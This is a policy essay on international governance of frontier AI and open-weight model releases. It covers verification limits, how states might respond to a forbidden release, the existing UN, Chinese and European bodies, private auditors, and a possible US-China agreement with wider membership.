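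Inspectors can count, number and seal chips in place, but this doesn't work for model weights, because a developer who gives someone a copy still has the original and nothing is missing. Physical measurements also help less with AI than with missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is no comparable way to detect whether an AI system will cause harm before it does.

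The atomic agency also has limited power to respond to cheating. It reports serious cases to the UN Security Council, where governments decide on any punishment. The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, could each veto punishment for their own breaches. But the agency did learn from its failure to find secret nuclear sites in Iraq. After the Gulf War revealed them, it began to consider intelligence from member states while keeping its own ability to check it. An AI body would need the same arrangement to find hidden data centres.

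The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with states outside the agreement. A state that has not joined can escape the restrictions by showing that it follows the rules anyway. The same exemption would be useful in an AI agreement, because it would reward a government for complying even if it dislikes the organisation that runs the agreement.

Trade restrictions would work for chips and paid AI services much as they do for chemicals, but they cannot make a published model scarce. Indirect uses were also hard to restrict under the protocol. Its parties restricted some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, but decided in 1993 that restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them wasn't feasible. A circuit board cleaned with a banned solvent looks like any other, and a customs officer likewise could not tell whether engineers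 had used a forbidden model to design a car.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares AI with successful arms control and finds it less favourable to cooperation on most of eight dimensions. The ratings are Dasdan's own qualitative judgements, but the contrast between chips and weights supports the same conclusion. Rules on public release may be a partial exception, because other states can see a breach without spies or inspectors.

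### After a forbidden release

Suppose a certified state lets a company publish a model with 200 billion weights, even though it failed the agreed test for cyberattacks. Compressed to half a byte per weight, the model takes up 100 gigabytes, which is too much for most people's computers, but a well-equipped workstation could run it.

Other governments should first warn software companies, banks, hospitals and others most at risk about what the model can do, without waiting to establish who was to blame. Defenders can also use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. Hospitals that cannot repair their equipment quickly might have to disconnect some of it in the meantime.

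On the same day, governments can ask the main hosting sites to remove the model file and any altered or compressed versions the sites can recognise. This won't remove private copies, but it will reduce casual use. Governments can also forbid cloud companies to run the model and businesses to build it into products. Because the model is so large, these bans would stop many people who had already downloaded it from using it.

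They then have to decide how to treat the state that allowed the release. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation before moving to focused investigations, temporary pauses at computing sites and partial penalties. They also suggest that a government that promptly reports a breach on its territory is probably not complicit, since it should normally learn of the breach before foreigners do. In this case the government permitted the release, and the organisation could suspend the state's certificate, which would trigger the trade restrictions in other members' laws.

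Cutting off the state's supply of advanced chips could slow work on the next model, but would not affect the one already published. It would work badly against a country that makes its own chips, and would also hurt universities and hospitals. Smugglers would try to get around it. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before the US Justice Department broke it up in 2025.

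Penalties may still deter future releases. If a state has a 20 per cent chance of being caught training a model in secret, the penalty must be more than five times the state's expected gain. A public release is almost certain to attract attention, so a penalty only slightly larger than the gain could be enough. States would have to agree on the penalty in advance and be willing to impose it on a powerful country, which is far from certain.

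Once a model has been released in breach of the agreement, no penalty can recall its weights or remove the abilities that other models have already learned from it. The state that allowed the release therefore cannot return to compliance the way a country that overproduces a restricted chemical can, by making less the following year. The agreement could at least require the state to give defenders the developer's test results and help pay for repairs abroad.

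In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (RAND, 2026), Sytsma argues that export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. In the long run, Sytsma thinks, preventing harm depends less on controlling models than on controlling the conditions that let people do harm with them. For cyberattacks, that would mean repairing more software flaws and keeping better backups. For biological weapons, governments would need companies that sell custom-made DNA to check what their customers were buying.

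## Who would run the body and who would join

No international organisation can currently declare a state in breach for allowing a forbidden model release, order a second test or suspend the state's certificate. Several international bodies work on AI, and governments created most of them in the past three years. These bodies can gather evidence, hold discussions and suggest standards, but national governments, the EU and, most often, developers still make the decisions about release.

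### The bodies that exist

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up two bodies for AI, one of which is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts from all five UN regions. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warned that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also said that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its work.

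Governments can discuss such evidence at the other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and will meet in New York in May 2027. All 193 UN members had a seat, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United Nations says the Dialogue is for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice on subjects that include open models. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. The General Assembly gave the panel three years but has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue.

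China has meanwhile founded a separate organisation, which Western governments have not joined. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there. The signatories included ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists 10 African and 12 Asian members, along with Russia, Brazil, Serbia and others.

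Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, analyses the agreement article by article. WAICO is meant to match countries that need AI with suppliers, help them build their own skills, align technical standards and encourage an open-source ecosystem, all for civilian purposes. Its Council tries to reach consensus but can otherwise decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, if two-thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend and 14 could carry a decision (Magliveras's figure of 13 is just short of two-thirds). But the agreement comes into force after only three ratifications. If WAICO had only three members, two could hold a meeting, and if one of them abstained, the other might decide alone.

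The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification of the World AI Cooperation Agreement on 6 November. China was the first of the 38 founding members at the time to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam had signed at the end of July.

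None of WAICO's listed functions lets it inspect a developer or delay a release. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments. Veronika Blablová reaches a similar view in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak think tank. Her reason is that most of WAICO's activities seem to be ones China already carries out with individual countries. She adds that it could still make AI safer by encouraging better testing of Chinese models, which many people use.

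The Council of Europe's AI convention has stronger legal force but a narrower scope. Governments that ratify it must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't cover national defence, allows exceptions for national security and leaves out most research on systems not yet available, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*. A laboratory could therefore use a highly capable model internally for months without the treaty applying. ENSURED's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study of the negotiations, describes the final text as a mixture of ambition and compromises made to reach consensus.

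The Council of Europe's AI convention had 21 signatories after Albania signed in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). It needs five ratifications to come into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which counts towards the total of five but not the required three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Canada, Israel and Japan have also signed, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

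National AI safety institutes do more of the technical work. In November 2024, ten governments and institutions, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched a network of these institutes. China was not among them. The network's members have held joint exercises in which several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare the results. Most of the institutes, including Britain's, have no legal power over developers.

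The United States and China also talk to each other directly. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to renew their AI talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), and they had held a first meeting by late September. Official statements reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit them to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The September summit between the two presidents ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). The incident channel was still being developed then (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence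 Incidents*).

Six American companies have made voluntary commitments under a White House accord of 29 September. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for their internal controls to follow in January. The accord does not bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba.

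| Institution | Assessing evidence | Deciding on release | Changing rules | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Annual reports | No | No, and it avoids recommendations | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discusses the panel's findings | No | No | No |
| WAICO | Only if its Council sets up a body for it | No | Can align members' standards | No |
| Network of safety institutes | Joint tests | No | Its own test methods | No |
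| Council of Europe convention | Each state assesses risks at home | Each state decides for itself | By treaty amendment | States report on themselves |
| US-China dialogue | Plans to exchange testing practices | No | No | Incident warnings only |
| White House accord | Outside auditors | Each company decides | Minimum controls for six companies | Auditors, for those companies |

The first column is fairly full, and better coordination might be enough to complete it. The second is empty at the international level. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous release would have to use its own law, as the United States did in June, or persuade the developer's home government to act.

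### One agency or a network

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three founders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, have called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate the most capable AI. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses earlier international regimes to examine the possible benefits and drawbacks of such a body.

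A central body has more political power than scattered ones, and it is cheaper to deal with. A small country might send one good team to a single organisation but could not follow seven. A well-designed central body can also discourage forum shopping, in which governments or companies take a question to whichever institution will give the answer they want. But it may be slow, and if its founders design it badly, everyone is stuck with the result. It also has to choose between strict rules, which discourage countries from joining, and weak ones that nearly all will accept. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a central body could work well if it covered a coherent set of issues, but that a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

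In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for leaving governance spread across many bodies. They consider consolidation premature because AI changes too quickly, and raises too many kinds of issue, for any one body to master. A network can try several approaches at once, so when some fail, the others can continue and governments can copy what works. The internet runs this way, with no central governing body, and its technical organisations have lasted for decades. Kerry and colleagues also think countries with similar interests can cooperate more deeply than the whole UN membership can.

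They compare governance to the internet's cables, where information takes the fastest available path around any failure. This is a good argument for sharing evidence through a network but a poor one for letting a network decide on releases, because a developer who wants to publish a dangerous model can likewise avoid strict countries and go to the most lenient one.

Many testers can usefully supply evidence to a single decision. Suppose ten countries test the same dangerous model, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. If one approval is enough for publication, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one country will approve it. If one objection is enough to pause the release, all ten would have to miss the danger, which is extremely unlikely. But if each country also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless model, letting any country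 pause a release would delay 65 per cent of harmless models. Requiring two objections would reduce this to 26 per cent and still stop nearly all the dangerous ones. Real laboratories share methods and therefore mistakes, so the safety margin would be smaller than in this example.

Networks also take work to run. Kerry and colleagues cite Metcalfe's law, which holds that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of points connected to it. The number of relationships to maintain grows in the same way. Ten bodies can form 45 pairs, and 20 can form 190. This work is hardest for poorer countries. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) cites a UN count in which seven states had adopted all the AI governance documents covered, while 118, mostly in the Global South, had adopted none.

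That count comes from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which considered a central agency in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), and decided against recommending one immediately. It preferred lighter institutions, including the scientific panel and the policy dialogue that the General Assembly has since created. It also doubted the comparison with nuclear energy, which depends on specific materials that states mostly control, whereas companies build the most powerful AI systems. But it left open the option of an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

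By that test, the case for central authority is stronger now than in 2024, at least for a few dangers. Open-weight models trail the best closed models in cyber abilities by months, and nobody can reverse a release. This reasoning does not apply to copyright, labelling or hiring software, where a country can correct a mistake later and learn from how others handled the problem. A small agency that could pause the release of models near an agreed danger threshold, using evidence from the existing institutes, would avoid most of the problems Cihon and colleagues associate with centralisation. It could still be slow if governments insisted on debating each case.

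### Private auditors

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American policy analyst Dean Ball proposed giving much of the work to private organisations. A government would authorise private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that chose to take part. In return, certified developers would receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies could hire specialists at market salaries and revise their standards without waiting for a legislature, and the government could withdraw authorisation from any that performed badly.

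The legal protection would be especially attractive to an American company that publishes weights, because the company cannot monitor what users do with them. It would matter much less to a Chinese company with no assets in the United States. Competing certifiers might also attract customers by being lenient. The government might notice only after an accident, and the person harmed would have lost the right to sue the developer. Private auditors therefore seem useful as a source of skilled testers, provided that somebody else makes the final decision and the developer cannot choose the auditor it expects to be most lenient.

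Companies already have considerable access to the people who would make such decisions. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others had lunch with the G7 leaders in June. In July the ITU launched a commission of about 44 people that includes heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. WAICO's agreement lets it accept corporate money if the Council approves and the money does not distort its aims. Corporate funding may be harmless for a training programme, but an agency that rules on model releases should not take money from the developers it judges.

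### What governments want

The American government prefers voluntary arrangements at home and selective partnerships abroad. At the Geneva Dialogue its representative, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. In a June order, Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Even the full 30 days would be too short for the 42-day provisional procedure suggested earlier for new dangers. The United States has recruited partners to Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories after a summit in June.

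American officials are more open to cooperating with China than their public statements suggest. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes talks on guardrails going ahead while Trump publicly rejected them. Former officials told Chow that the talks serve American interests because they offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House committed to another meeting by November.

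China presents itself as the partner of countries that the United States has left behind. President Xi has promised developing countries AI training, new cooperation centres and an AI-powered weather warning system, and has urged the world to adopt open-source AI. China supports a role for the UN but favours the forums where governments have the most control. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, writing in the CEIAS collection, objects that the "cyber sovereignty" China promotes means in practice accepting state control of information. He expects WAICO to make China's approach seem normal to officials, who may then support it in more influential forums. China has also drafted controls on exporting the most capable models, so its position on openness is less settled than Xi's speeches imply.

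The EU's representative in Geneva called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against competition that lowers standards, which the EU wants rules to prevent. The EU already has binding law and has ratified the Council of Europe's convention, so an international agreement that resembled European law would cost its companies little. But it also joined Pax Silica in June, because it depends on foreign chips and models.

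Developing countries mostly want the means to use and build AI. Before the Geneva Dialogue, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but civil society sent in more than any other group, so the suggestions are an uncertain guide to official policy. For example, the request for "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) came from campaigners, though some governments may agree with it. Under this principle, which comes from climate agreements, everyone has duties, but those who contributed most to the problem and are most able to act do more.

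Developing countries do not form a bloc either. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Kenya, which also signed in Shanghai, was a founding member of the network of safety institutes and took part in G7 discussions as a partner country. Governments that depend on imported AI have good reason to keep several suppliers. For the same reason, they would probably join a new agency if it offered them something and did not require them to give up their other ties.

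### Why each side fears holding back alone

An open-weight model gives a country with no leading developer access that no foreign government can switch off. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion said that after the order against Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models. Some participants thought China had done more to help poorer countries through its open models than through diplomacy. A rule against publishing certain models would therefore take away something these countries value, to guard against a danger they may consider less urgent than a shortage of doctors or teachers.

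The United States and China each worry more that the other will publish a model like one they have withheld. The table gives invented scores for one country, and higher is better. The other country faces the same choice.

| | The other holds back | The other publishes |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 0 |
| It publishes | 2 | 1 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, but a country that holds back alone does worst. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Early warnings and shared tests would help by reducing the loss from holding back alone. If they raised that country's payoff from 0 to 0.5, it would need only a 33 per cent chance that the other would hold back.

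Now suppose that publishing alone brings a commercial advantage worth 4 instead of 2. Each country would then do better by publishing, whatever it expected the other to do, and more trust would not change that. To hold back, each would need a penalty for publishing or a reward for not publishing, worth more than one point. A score of 2 seems more realistic for a model that helps people make a contagious weapon, because the country that published it would be in danger too. If a model is only very good at finding software flaws, a government might well expect to gain more than it lost by publishing it. An agreement on biological dangers should therefore be easier to reach, as Amodei also thinks.

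Identical rules would affect the United States and China differently. The leading American companies already keep their best models closed, so limits on publishing weights would mostly affect Chinese developers. Limits on training compute would mostly affect American developers, because the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to the UN panel's figures. Each government can therefore see the other's preferred proposal as a restriction on itself. A bargain would probably require China to delay releasing models that failed a common test and the United States to warn China early about dangerous abilities in closed American models.

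China might lose less from such a bargain than its enthusiasm for open source suggests. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, argues that open weights have won Chinese models users worldwide but left their developers little power to set prices, since anyone can run the same model more cheaply. A developer that had to keep one dangerous model closed could still sell access to it. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion had already noticed commercial pressure moving Chinese companies towards staged releases. The Chinese government would still give up some influence, since free models are a large part of what it offers other countries.

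### What members could get in return

Countries that agreed not to publish or host the most dangerous models would need something in return. The most obvious offer is hosted access, which need not be expensive. A centre with 1,000 H100 chips, running a model with 40 billion active parameters at a tenth of the chips' theoretical speed, could produce about 108 billion tokens a day, or more than 10,000 for each of ten million people. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $30 million, plus the cost of servers, power and staff. An international fund could pay for dozens of such centres for far less than one large company spends on AI in a year.

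The location and terms of access would matter as much as the money. A centre in Nairobi would reassure Kenya more than a promise of access to servers in Virginia, but the developer would worry about theft of the weights. Several regional centres, each with strict security and models from more than one country, might be an acceptable compromise. Guterres has called for "locked-in" access for developing countries. That guarantee would have little credibility without safeguards, such as a requirement that the agency give notice and hold a vote before anyone cut off a member.

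Members could also receive help with testing. A country without a safety institute could send staff to work in another country's laboratory, take part in joint tests and receive warnings about new dangers before the public did. Even a government that cared mainly about development would benefit, because it would learn which models suited its schools and clinics.

The United States could offer easier access to chips. Its November rule requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia and Brazil, both of which signed the WAICO agreement. It could relax that requirement for countries that kept reliable chip records and enforced the agreed hosting rules. But if only Washington could grant the reward, members might see the agency as a tool of American policy. China has a similar problem with WAICO. The offer would be more credible if the agency confirmed that a country had met published conditions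 and the exporter had to accept its finding, though neither power has shown much willingness to give up that discretion.

Hosted access would not satisfy everyone. A ministry adapting a model to a local language may need the weights, as may a researcher studying how the model works. A version without the dangerous knowledge might be enough for both, if methods like GRAM turn out to work on large models.

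### An agreement between two states

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of what matters in the short run. Together they have about 90 per cent of the measured supercomputing power, nearly all the leading developers, and the companies behind two of the main sites for sharing models, Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope. Two governments can also agree on a text faster than the UN's 193 member states. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

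But the agreement would become less effective as other countries caught up. As training becomes more efficient, developers in France, Canada, South Korea and elsewhere could build equally capable models without being bound by it, and distillation might help them do so sooner. The two governments would also need other countries' help with hosting sites, cloud companies and criminal prosecutions. Governments that had no part in making the rules would have less reason to spend money enforcing them.

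Other governments might also doubt the motives behind rules set by two countries that had already trained the strongest models. Those two countries would decide what everyone else could download while keeping the strongest models for their own armies and companies. A government in Africa or Latin America could reasonably ask why its hospitals should bear the risk of an attack and lose a free model when it has no vote.

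The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, but it could not come into force until they, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. The treaty lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to the rest. Most other states joined anyway, partly because they feared nuclear-armed neighbours and partly because they were promised help with civilian nuclear power and progress towards disarmament. Many members still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept those promises. An AI agreement that offered access in return for restraint would face the same complaint if members did not get that access.

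The United States and China could begin with a narrow agreement on testing and notice, and commit from the start to opening it to any country that accepted the same duties. Kerry and colleagues oppose a central authority, but they also expect wider coalitions to form from a core, and they think no broad agreement on military AI is possible until these two countries agree.

A larger agency would then need a council that both powers could tolerate and other countries could influence. The International Civil Aviation Organization divides its 36 council seats among countries of chief importance in air transport, countries that contribute most to air navigation, and countries chosen so that every major region is represented. An AI council could combine seats for countries with leading developers, for those that provide testing or computing centres, and for each region. It could also adopt the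 Montreal Protocol's double majority, so that a binding pause on a release would need support from most countries with leading developers and most of the others.

The first group has only two countries, so a majority requires both, and the United States and China would each have a veto. They would probably refuse to join without one. But the veto should apply only to binding pauses. The agency's laboratories should be free to test a model and warn members about it without a vote. China or the United States could still protect one of its own companies from a pause, but banks and hospitals in other countries would know what the testers had found.
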